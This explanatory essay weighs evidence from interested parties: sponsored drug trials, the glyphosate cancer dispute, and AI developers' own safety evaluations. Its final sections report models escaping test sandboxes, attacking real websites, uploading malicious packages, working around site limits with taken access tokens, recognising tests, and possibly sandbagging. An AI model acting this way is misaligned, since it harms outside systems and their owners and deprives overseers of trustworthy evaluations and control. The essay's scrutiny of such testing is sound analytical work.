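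The correction requires knowing the number of trials, which a sponsor has no reason to volunteer. An earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Sample Selection* (2017), adds that uncertainty about how much picking took place tends to hurt the reader. Registration reduces that uncertainty. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the sponsor picked the result from five trials. If a registry lowers that estimate to 5%, the likelihood ratio of a favourable result rises from 6.5 to 13.8. It would be 16 if the reader could rule out picking entirely.

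When a trial names its main outcome and analysis in advance, readers can check whether either was changed later. Open data let other researchers redo the analysis and check the result. Each safeguard should reduce the part of the discount for sponsorship that covers the problem it solves. Some discount may remain, because open data from one trial don't reveal a second, unpublished trial, and a registered trial can still have a weak comparator. A reader who can see that the comparator was weak should adjust for that directly.

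Registration can also benefit the sponsor. Suppose a regulator approves a drug only if it is at least 80% sure that the drug works. If it knew that the company had run only one trial, it would be 87% sure about the drug in the example and would approve it. If it thought there was an even chance that the company had picked the trial from five, it would be only 74% sure and would refuse. An honest company that ran a single trial would then be refused approval because it couldn't prove that it had run only one. Di Tillio and colleagues describe situations like this as a credibility crisis, in which the researcher and the evaluator would both gain from strict procedures that credibly prevent manipulation.

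That argument assumes that readers discount selected results correctly, and they may not. A laboratory experiment, also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*, had people play researchers and evaluators. The researchers selected their samples much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators' behavior differed significantly from its predictions, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the samples. If evaluators generally discount too little, companies have less reason to limit their own ability to select results than the theory suggests.

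### What doctors do with a funding disclosure

The 2012 experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues tested how readers adjust for a study's funding. Of the 503 internists they invited, 269 responded. Each doctor read three abstracts about invented drugs. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* lists these as lampytinib for high cholesterol, bondaglutaraz for diabetes and provasinab for angina. Each abstract described a trial with high, medium or low rigour, and either named a large drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention funding. Combining the drugs, levels of rigour and kinds of funding made 27 possible abstracts, and every doctor saw each level of rigour and each kind of funding once.

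The odds that a doctor would be more willing to prescribe the drug were about three times as high after reading about a high-rigour trial as after a medium-rigour one (odds ratio 3.07), and about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had (odds ratio 0.52). Doctors were also less confident in the results when the abstract named a company as the funder than when it didn't mention funding (odds ratio 0.71).

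The doctors also rated the trial as less rigorous when a company had paid for it (0.63), although the abstract described the same methods. A doctor could easily count the funding twice, by lowering the rating for rigour because of the funder and then trusting the result less because of both the low rating and the funder. The experiment doesn't show how many doctors reasoned like this, or whether they were rating the parts of the trial that an abstract leaves out.

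Some discount was reasonable, because readers learn very little from an abstract about the methods in the wide sense, and the equation's condition is far from met. The Incidental Economist also considers a discount rational if hidden problems are more common in industry research, though it is unclear how large the discount should be. A discount is compatible with the researchers' view that rigour should be a primary determinant of credibility. In the worked example, the trial's power and error rate set the ratio at 16, and the sponsor's behaviour then reduced it.

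It is harder to say whether the doctors discounted too much. The odds ratios describe their ratings on a scale, not their beliefs about whether a drug works, so 0.52 isn't comparable to the fall from 16 to 4.4. The experiment also didn't vary whether the result was good or bad for the company, so it can't show whether doctors give extra weight to results that go against the company's interest.

Doctors differed in how they responded to company funding, which suggests that some were reacting to more than the evidence. MM&M, a medical marketing magazine, reports that older doctors and those trained in the United States were especially unlikely to prescribe drugs tested in company-funded trials, but a doctor's age has no bearing on whether a company has hidden a trial. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, disclosure made no clear difference overall, but psychiatrists who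 saw drug company representatives or received company money found the trial more credible, and those with more research experience found it less credible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a trial's conclusions.

Kesselheim and colleagues worried that excessive scepticism could keep useful results from reaching patients, since companies have paid for many important drug trials. They thought disclosure mattered less than preventing selective reporting, opening protocols and data, and having independent reviewers check the outcomes. A doctor who knew that the maker of lampytinib had registered one trial and published it would have much less reason to care who had paid for it.

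## A contested case with interests on both sides

In the dispute over whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer, both the manufacturer and the lawyers suing it have money at stake, and scientists on both sides have taken money. In a drug trial, the drug's maker is often the only party with much money at stake. Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, which Monsanto introduced in 1974. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 and has faced thousands of lawsuits from people with cancer, particularly non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of blood cancers.

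In March 2015, 17 experts met at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, and classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC (2015) described the evidence from exposed people as "limited" and the evidence from animals as "sufficient". Regulators in the United States and Europe disagreed, as did a panel on pesticide residues that the World Health Organization runs jointly with the UN's food agency.

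| Body | What it judged | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| IARC | Whether glyphosate can cause cancer | Probably carcinogenic |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Mainly pure glyphosate in the diet | Not likely to be carcinogenic |
| European Chemicals Agency | Whether glyphosate can cause cancer | Not classified as a carcinogen |
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | Safety of glyphosate as a pesticide | Animal data do not support a link |
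| Joint panel on pesticide residues | Mainly residues in food | Unlikely to cause cancer through the diet |

### Different questions, different studies

The usual explanation is that IARC assesses hazard and regulators assess risk. IARC defines a hazard as something that can cause cancer "under some circumstances", a definition Bayer quotes on its website. Risk also depends on how much people are exposed to it. If glyphosate caused cancer only in people who sprayed it every week, it would be a hazard but pose no risk to someone eating bread. In that case, IARC and the residues panel could both be right.

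This can't be the whole explanation, because the European Chemicals Agency classifies hazards too. The agencies also disagreed on much the same question about rats and mice. Christopher Portier, a biostatistician who advised IARC's panel, notes that IARC thought the animal data sufficient to show that glyphosate causes cancer in animals, while the EPA and both European agencies thought the data did not support a link with cancer.

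The EPA and IARC were not always considering the same substance, though. Farmers spray products that contain surfactants as well as glyphosate, to help the weedkiller work. *Genotoxicity Assays Published since 2016 Shed New Light on the Oncogenic Potential* explains that the EPA followed federal law by focusing on pure glyphosate in the diet, whereas IARC gave heavy weight to studies of people exposed to the products. *Glyphosate & Glyphosate Formulations*, from the US government's National Toxicology Program, suggests that this difference matters. In its tests, pure glyphosate had only weak effects on cells, at concentrations far above typical exposures, and the other ingredients probably caused most of the products' effects. But IARC judged the animal evidence "sufficient" for pure glyphosate as well, so the extra ingredients can't fully explain the disagreement either.

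The agencies also drew on different studies. Companies that want to sell a pesticide generally have to run a two-year cancer study in rodents and give regulators the results, but IARC uses only publicly available evidence. In one industry study, six of 51 female rats on the highest dose developed a mammary cancer, compared with two of 51 untreated rats, a difference that could easily be due to chance. IARC (2018) records that the panel couldn't evaluate the study because too few of its data were public.

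The contrast is sharpest for tests of genetic damage. According to *Genotoxicity Assays Published since 2016 Shed New Light on the Oncogenic Potential*, the EPA relied mostly on tests by or for manufacturers, almost all of them negative. IARC relied mostly on published tests, over 70% of which had at least one positive response. Funding may explain some of the difference, but the manufacturers' tests were also mainly in bacteria, while many of the published ones used whole products or other kinds of cells. Academics can also leave uninteresting negative results unpublished, whereas a manufacturer has to submit the studies a regulator requires. Neither collection is a fair sample of all the tests that anyone might have run.

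### Reading the same tumours

Experts with the same rodent data can disagree about which tumours glyphosate caused. Suppose four groups of 50 rats receive increasing doses, starting from none, and a certain tumour develops in 0, 1, 2 and 4 rats respectively. A trend test, which checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. Comparing only the highest dose with no dose gives about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A toxicologist who relies on the trend test would report a cancer finding, while one who relies on the second comparison would not.

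Portier relied on trend tests alone. At a 2018 trial, he testified to about 30 tumour findings and agreed that this was more than IARC, the EPA or EFSA had identified (transcript from the law firm Wisner Baum, 2018). Whether 30 is a lot depends on how many tests he ran. If he ran 40 tests on each of 15 studies, chance alone would produce up to 30 significant results at the 5% level, and fewer if many of the tumours were too rare to reach significance. A reader can check this without knowing who paid Portier, as long as he reports every test.

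### The farmers' study

The largest study of people is the Agricultural Health Study, which has followed farmers and their families in Iowa and North Carolina since 1993. Pelouze (2018), in *Cancer researcher*, gives its size as 89,000 people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which does not sell glyphosate, paid for it. FactCheck.org reports in *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026) that results published in 2017 showed no association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma or other cancers.

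IARC's panel had an earlier null result from the same study but couldn't use the newer data because they were still unpublished. The panel's chair, Aaron Blair, had worked on them. Genetic Literacy Project, a website very critical of IARC, retells a 2017 Reuters report in which Blair said the data would have made a rating of "probably carcinogenic" less likely. He said the researchers had not published in time because there was too much data for one paper. IARC's rule against using unpublished data lets outsiders check what its panels read, but here it kept out good evidence without any company needing to hide it.

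The study's researchers asked farmers about pesticides and then waited to see who became ill. This avoids a problem with many of the other studies, which used a case-control design and so started with people who already had lymphoma. Those people may try harder than healthy people to remember past exposures, which can make a harmless chemical look dangerous. The farmers may also have misremembered, but errors unrelated to later illness would usually hide a real effect rather than create a false one.

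Combining the studies gives a modest association. *Exposure to Glyphosate-Based Herbicides and Risk for Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma* (2019) pooled the newer farm data with five case-control studies, using the most heavily exposed groups where possible. Genetic Literacy Project (2019) reports its result as an increase in risk of up to 41%. An earlier meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of glyphosate exposure and risk of lymphohematopoietic cancers* (2016), compared any use with none and found a 30% increase, with a confidence interval from zero to 60%. William Heydens, a Monsanto executive, had commented on a confidential draft by its authors, Chang and Delzell, but the published paper still reported an association.

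Farmers who use glyphosate often use other pesticides, and those might explain the association. *The NIH Glyphosate Report*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux, separates the farm studies that adjusted for other chemicals from those that did not. The combined ratio was 1.04 (0.90 to 1.20) in the three studies that adjusted, which is no clear increase, and 1.90 (1.22 to 2.96) in the two that did not. The studies are few and the source is weak, but this is the pattern to expect if other chemicals, or poorer methods generally, account for much of the association.

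IARC and the regulators therefore disagree in large part because they asked different questions, assessed different substances and selected different studies. The rest of the disagreement is mostly about how to interpret rodent tumours and imperfect studies of people. Two panels can honestly disagree about these, though someone with an interest in the outcome could have influenced which studies existed and how others understood them.

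### The review that Monsanto helped to write

In 2000, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. It became one of the most cited articles on glyphosate. In 2017, a lawsuit made public an email in which a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having the company write it. The outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

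The journal took another eight years to retract it. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the notice appeared online in November 2025, after the scholars Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked for a retraction that July. Law360's *Journal Editor Retracts Article On Safety Of Roundup Due To ‘Critical Issues’* (2025) dates the formal retraction to December 5.

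The editor, Martin van den Berg, retracted the article partly because Monsanto employees had apparently helped write it without credit as authors, and he could not tell which parts were theirs. Common Dreams' *Journal Finally Retracts Roundup Cancer Study Reliant on Monsanto Research and Ghostwriting* quotes other reasons from his notice: the conclusions about cancer relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, the authors had left out other long-term studies that existed by 1999, and Monsanto may have made undisclosed payments to them. Van den Berg took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

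Bayer says the article properly disclosed Monsanto's role by thanking the company's scientists in the acknowledgements for "significant contributions". Williams's college said in 2017 that it had found no evidence that he broke its rule against ghostwriting. The other two authors had died, and Williams did not reply to van den Berg.

More than 60 scientists have called for the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that van den Berg identified no scientific error. They say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto couldn't have shared them, and that the original article disclosed this limit. They add that later reviewers who had all the studies reached similar conclusions.

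Some of those later reviewers were less independent than this suggests. Helmut Greim, lead author of a 2015 review they cite, also signed the call to reverse the retraction, and the Monsanto email had suggested adding his name to a paper. Williams himself was lead author of a 2016 review they cite, which the journal corrected in 2018. According to Retraction Watch, three of Williams's glyphosate papers needed corrections that year because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or its involvement. *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes a further investigation, with no outcome yet, into papers whose authors appear in Monsanto's documents.

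The regulators are better support for the defenders' argument, because they read the original studies and didn't rely on the review. EFSA said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment.

A careful reader in 2000 could have found some of the review's faults without any emails. The reader could see that it relied on company studies and included none from competitors, and a regulator could have asked for the missing ones. But nobody could have worked out from the methods who had written the review. Authorship matters here because the review seemed to be a second opinion from three outside scientists who had examined Monsanto's evidence and agreed with the company. If Monsanto's staff wrote it, it is closer to the company's opinion of its own evidence, which readers already had.

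Even for someone who now ignores the review, the retraction is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer, because it does not change which tumours the rats had in the original studies. Monsanto's interest is still a reason to check how the company ran those studies, and regulators who have the full reports can do much of this.

People on both sides of the dispute over the retraction have interests in it. Borgert and colleagues point out that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to anti-industry lawsuits, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research. Ten of the 66 signatories on the other side also reported ties, including Christopher Borgert, who had taken part in regulatory or legal proceedings for parties with a possible interest in glyphosate. These interests matter little for the main claims, because anyone can read the Monsanto email and look up who owned the missing studies.

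### The adviser whom plaintiffs' lawyers paid

Bayer's defenders have their own example in Portier. He attended IARC's meeting as an "invited specialist", and on March 29, 2015, nine days after IARC announced its classification, two law firms hired him to help with lawsuits over glyphosate. The date comes from the Genetic Literacy Project's *Probably carcinogenic = possible bounty by the millions for predatory law firms*. Another article on the site, drawing on Portier's sworn deposition, reports that he charged $450 an hour and had billed one firm $160,000 by June 2017. The Genetic Literacy Project also dates his contact with one of that firm's lawyers to two months before the meeting.

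Legal Newsline says that Portier was already working for one of the firms on a different case and had not told IARC. It also accuses him of lobbying European regulators without disclosing his ties to the lawyers. At the 2018 trial, Monsanto's lawyer asked Portier whether he had been a litigation consultant for an American law firm when he went to the meeting, and he answered no. Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the deposition, interviewed Portier, and called most of the accusations false. In a fuller copy of its defence on GMWatch, the group explains that invited specialists could not draft text or make recommendations that might influence the outcome.

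The timing weakens the claim that lawyers bought the classification, because they signed Portier's glyphosate contract after the panel had decided. Portier also wasn't one of the 17 experts who made the decision. He could still have hoped for such work, and an adviser can influence a discussion without drafting anything. IARC's report wouldn't show whether he influenced this one. But a reader can check the panel's reasons against the studies it cites without trusting Portier.

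His later work deserves more skepticism. By the time he testified, lawyers whose case depended on glyphosate being dangerous had been paying him for more than two years, and he was reporting more tumours than any of the agencies. The payments are a reason to find out how many tests he ran and whether he would have chosen the same ones without the contract. Once another statistician has rerun all the tests, the payments should matter very little, just as Monsanto's authorship matters little once a regulator has read the original rat studies.

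### New studies and rulings

In June 2025, the Ramazzini Institute in Italy published a study in which more than 1,000 rats received pure glyphosate or one of two commercial products, starting before birth. Relative to body weight, the lowest dose was the daily intake that the European Union considers acceptable for people, and the highest was 100 times that. Nass's *What is the most recent, independent evidence that glyphosate and the mixtures* reprints the abstract, which reports increases in tumours at many sites, including leukaemia. Environmental Health News' *New study links common weed killer glyphosate to several cancers* reports that some increases appeared even at the lowest dose.

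Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, replies that the increases were inconsistent and mostly at the highest dose. The study tested three substances at three doses in both sexes and looked for many kinds of tumour, so some positive results are likely by chance. It still matters because a manufacturer didn't run it. Its disagreement with most of the company studies could be a sign of a funding effect or of something peculiar to one laboratory. A repeat by a different laboratory, with the main tumours named in advance, would help distinguish these explanations.

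A second major publication is a US government review of the evidence, which the health department requested in late 2025 from the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), part of the NIH. The department's head, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a longtime critic of glyphosate and was on the plaintiffs' legal team that won a 2018 verdict over Roundup, according to Hindustan Times' *Bayer Clears Major Roundup Hurdle, but a New Study Raises Cancer Link*. A reader who distrusts reviews that Monsanto ordered therefore has a similar reason to scrutinize this one.

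In November 2026, NIEHS posted three papers, none of which contains new experiments. Truthout's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* quotes their conclusion that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", although the effects were generally small and not every study found them. NIEHS rated two of the human studies as high quality, including the farmers' study, and Health Nerd points out that neither shows a clear link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma overall. The NIEHS scientists saw increases in every study, but for different types of lymphoma, and wrote that they could not reasonably rule out chance.

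Anyone can also see from NIEHS's *Protocol Development* that the plan changed. The protocols originally included steps for grading the strength of the evidence, but the team dropped them when it turned the work into journal articles. The papers therefore have no grade to compare with IARC's "limited" and "sufficient". The protocol doesn't show whether politics played any part. But scientists who only wanted to please Kennedy would have been unlikely to volunteer that the association might be due to chance.

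The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) blames the EPA's different conclusion on the agency's protocol and says the agency repeatedly departed from its own cancer guidelines. The group campaigns against pesticides, but it has some support from a federal appeals court, which overturned the EPA's safety decision in 2022 because the agency had not adequately considered the risks. Food Safety Magazine reports that the EPA then withdrew the decision. The agency expects to issue a new one by early 2027.

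Two other legal events are much weaker evidence about the science. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that people cannot sue under state law over a missing cancer warning if the EPA approved the label without one. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the question was which law governs labels. In November, a judge approved a $7.25 billion settlement of most Roundup claims. Bayer might reasonably pay that to end years of lawsuits whether or not glyphosate causes cancer.

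The overall evidence changes little if we leave out both the 2000 review and Portier's paid work. The farmers' study still shows no clear increase in lymphoma, the pooled studies show a modest one, and toxicologists disagree about the rat studies. These findings fit either no effect or a small effect on people who spray glyphosate often. If 20 of every 1,000 such people would develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma anyway, a 41% increase would mean about eight more cases, while the farmers' study suggests a number closer to zero. There is little evidence that the traces in food cause cancer. For people who spray the products, the most useful new study would measure their exposure directly and separate the effects of glyphosate from those of the other ingredients.

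## Safety evaluations that AI developers run on their own systems

Regulators could check Monsanto's rat studies by reading the company's full reports, but someone checking an AI safety test usually has only the system card. The company that built the model usually ran the test. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. There was little outside testing, the same evaluators worked for several developers, and some had received funding from the developers they helped to evaluate. The paper covers only what companies and funders disclose.

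### What the developer decides

A developer chooses which tests to run, and readers can't see which ones it dropped or never tried unless it published a plan beforehand. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 evaluations by outsiders, covering subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental cost and the working conditions of people who label training data. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but only the developers could report reliably on matters such as costs and where their data came from. Interviews suggested that companies gave these disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell the product or meet a legal requirement, which is a more innocent explanation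 than concealment but leaves readers without the same information.

The developer also decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, and even testers with no commercial interest can put in too little. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, limited one set of cybersecurity tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI said this limit led it to understate what the models could do, and that it had used up to 100 million tokens in experiments. Readers can check whether a system card gives the token limit, the tools and the number of attempts, but they can't tell from the card how much better the model would have done with a more determined tester.

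Companies also change their models during testing, so it matters which version was tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found it more prone to strategic deception than any other leading model it had studied. Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail* notes that this snapshot lacked some of the final version's mitigations. Anthropic judged the model about as prone to misbehave overall as its earlier models. Both findings may be right, but Apollo's test can't confirm that the mitigations worked. Results can also depend on safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, with stronger protections against misuse in Fable, so a test of one may not show what a user could do with the other. Readers can allow for these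 differences only if the system card states exactly which version and safeguards were tested.

Developers also have to decide how bad a result must be before they act on it. They set out these thresholds in safety frameworks, their published policies for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", and several companies measured their risks relative to their competitors'. Some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The scores cover only written promises, and a company may be more careful in practice than its policy requires. But readers can't check whether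 a model has crossed a threshold unless the company says what counts as crossing it.

Finally, the developer decides what to publish. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside organisations. It scored how fully each report covered a subject, from 0 for nothing to 2 for comprehensive, but did not judge the quality of the tests. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers had evaluated, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how the company chose and paid them. Seven of the 20 specified access or resources such as computing power and time. Three gave details of how the organisation chose its evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and these details mostly concerned people hired for comparison with the model, not the main testers. The missing details are roughly what a medical reviewer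 would need to judge how much control a sponsor had.

Corrections to Anthropic's own documents show how much readers have to take on trust. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, the company clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for a later model, Mythos 5, because it described a grading change that had not been applied in the runs behind the published scores. The company deserves credit for listing these corrections, but a reader of the original versions would have had little chance of spotting either mistake.

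### Twenty failures in a row

If a developer asks a model to carry out a dangerous task 20 times and it fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. A model that succeeds 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.86²⁰), and a more capable model has a smaller chance. The limit is the same whether a company, a government or a rival ran the test, provided that the attempts are independent. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 consecutive failures.

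A 14% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Over 20 attempts, they would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The 14% upper bound applies only to the model as the testers set it up. If better tools and longer runs would triple its success rate, someone who used them could succeed up to 42% of the time. Repeating the test with the same poor tools wouldn't solve this. If the token limit stops every run before the model could finish, even a thousand failures wouldn't show whether it can do the task.

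With good elicitation, a weak model might succeed on 1% of attempts and a strong one on 30%. The weak model would then have an 82% chance of failing all 20 attempts, and the strong one less than a 0.1% chance. Twenty failures are therefore about 1,000 times as likely if the model is weak. But this ratio falls quickly if the developer's interest leads the reader to suspect that the set-up was too poor for any model to succeed.

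| Chance that the set-up would make any model fail | Likelihood ratio of 20 failures, weak model against strong |
|---|---|
| 0% | About 1,000 |
| 2% | About 40 |
| 20% | About 4 |

A developer that wants to release a model has less reason to look for a better set-up after a reassuring result than after an alarming one. A reader who knows only that the developer ran the test should therefore take the lower rows seriously. The developer can address this concern by publishing the set-up and showing that the model succeeds at an easier version of the task with the same tools. This would justify more confidence than another 20 failures at the original task.

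Short tests can also miss a capability because they include too few attempts. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated cyberattack that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. A model with a 30% success rate fails three times in a row about a third of the time, so a tester who stopped after three attempts could easily have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

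### Which answer the developer wants

A drug company nearly always wants a trial to show that its drug works, but it is harder to guess what an AI developer wants a safety evaluation to show. A low danger score makes it easier to release a model, often with fewer restrictions. But a model that can break into computers can also find security holes in customers' software, a service they will pay for. An alarming result might also help a company argue for a policy it favours, such as licensing rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

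In April 2026, Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too risky for general release because it could help hackers, and initially limited access to around 40 organisations responsible for critical computer systems. Two months later, the company launched Fable 5, a version with strict safeguards, at about twice the price of its previous public model. Financial Express' *What is Claude Fable 5?* adds that Anthropic had announced within the past week that it planned to sell shares to the public. The warning therefore also advertised a product, whether or not Anthropic intended it to.

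AISI's tests support Anthropic's claim about what Mythos could do. Shah reports that AISI found the model a step up from earlier ones at a time when cyber abilities were already improving quickly. These tests are better evidence than the opinions of people who dismissed the claims as marketing hype, or of the blogger thezvi, who in *Claude Mythos* thought it safe to assume that the published findings were legitimate. The tests don't settle whether a general release would have been too dangerous.

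When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it made claims about the model's hacking ability that served opposite interests. It reported that the model had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, which helps to sell it. It also said the model could not carry out cyber operations completely on its own while developing novel attacks, which kept it below one of the company's risk thresholds. A sceptical reader should check the first claim for exaggeration and the second for understatement.

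No fixed discount can correct for both developers that want reassurance and developers that want to cause alarm. Suppose a fair test gives the right answer 90% of the time, so a reassuring or alarming result has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of what it indicates. A developer that wants reassurance then turns a third of the alarming results into reassuring ones, perhaps by rerunning the test or changing how it scores the answers. Its reassuring results now have a ratio of only 2.3, while its alarming results still have a ratio of 9. If a developer that wants to cause alarm does the reverse, its alarming results have a ratio of 2.3 and its reassuring results have a ratio of 9.

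A reader who gives every developer's result a ratio of 4 will trust the convenient results too much and the inconvenient ones too little. If the reader thinks the developer is equally likely to want either answer, the right ratio is about 3.3 for both. So a result against the developer's interest deserves extra weight only when the reader has some idea which answer the developer wants.

### The low-risk rating of Mythos 5.2

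Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low. One of the tests behind this judgment used a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computer environment that is supposed to keep a model away from outside systems. It had more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share in which each model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox:

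| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

With this many scenarios, chance would normally move the last figure by less than one percentage point. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is not meaningful, but the fall from Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be due to chance. Whether the model would show the same restraint outside a test remains an open question.

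Anthropic itself reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and that this made their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. AISI also tested a pre-release version, which considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

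According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, for example to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. The 3.1% could therefore come from a model that follows restrictions or from one that follows them only when it suspects a test. Running another thousand scenarios that the model is equally likely to recognise as tests wouldn't show which explanation is right.

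Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which it had told models they were in a simulation, and the models attacked systems that turned out to be real. A model that thinks its actions have no real consequences may do things it wouldn't do in ordinary work. Transcripts of ordinary work are therefore better evidence. Anthropic says it reviewed internal transcripts and also used outside testing and research into the model's inner workings, but the public mostly sees its conclusions from that material.

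AISI's 96% doesn't contradict the low rating, because it measures how the model interpreted the test, not how much harm the model would do. But it does weaken the sandbox result as support for that rating. The rating doesn't seem to follow the sandbox result closely anyway. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating for the previous models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents. The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2 even though the rate of sandbox violations had dropped by more than four-fifths. That may well be sensible caution, but a reader can't tell what result would have changed the rating.

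thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity thresholds, while tentatively agreeing that the risk of misalignment is low. He objects much more strongly to a third judgment, about whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the rate of progress, and the company said it believed that internal use of Mythos 5.2 fell short of this. A few days earlier, METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, had estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times. The 95% interval that thezvi quotes runs from 1.62 to 2.28, so it includes 2.

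The estimate concerned a newer internal model, not Mythos 5.2. That weakens the objection, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability. The day after the launch, Anthropic updated the filing for its planned share sale to acknowledge that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Its policy covers both observed and expected progress, so the filing doesn't strictly contradict the claim about Mythos 5.2. But the acknowledgment was important, and someone who read only the system card would have missed it. Investors may also see faster research as a reason to buy shares, even though it is a reason for tighter precautions in a safety assessment.

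METR had tested an early version of the model that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. During training, Anthropic had limited the model's gains in certain research skills that could speed up AI development. thezvi thinks it plausible that the company did so to stay below the threshold. If the training removed the ability, the threshold worked by giving the company a reason to build a less dangerous model. If the training only lowered the score, the threshold made the model look safer than it was. Testing the final version with strong elicitation would help show which happened.

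### The unintended actions

Anthropic's reports about its models' misbehaviour at first appear to be results against the company's interest. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on July 23, 2026, after OpenAI admitted that its own models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same day, Anthropic found signs that Claude may have reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. The earliest incidents had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months.

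Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gave the first public explanation, which was that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A later assessment, based on a scan of 481 million transcripts, described four models that had reached the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that one uploaded a malicious software package and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The same outside partner had built the evaluations in all four cases, so involving an outsider had not prevented a basic error in the test. AISI also mentions an incident during its own testing.

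On October 9, Anthropic described further cases, this time on live websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company attributed most of them to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. After an error in a university's public analysis tool, for example, Mythos Preview found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server and used that flaw to finish its calculations. An unreleased model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's map and used them to query the server directly.

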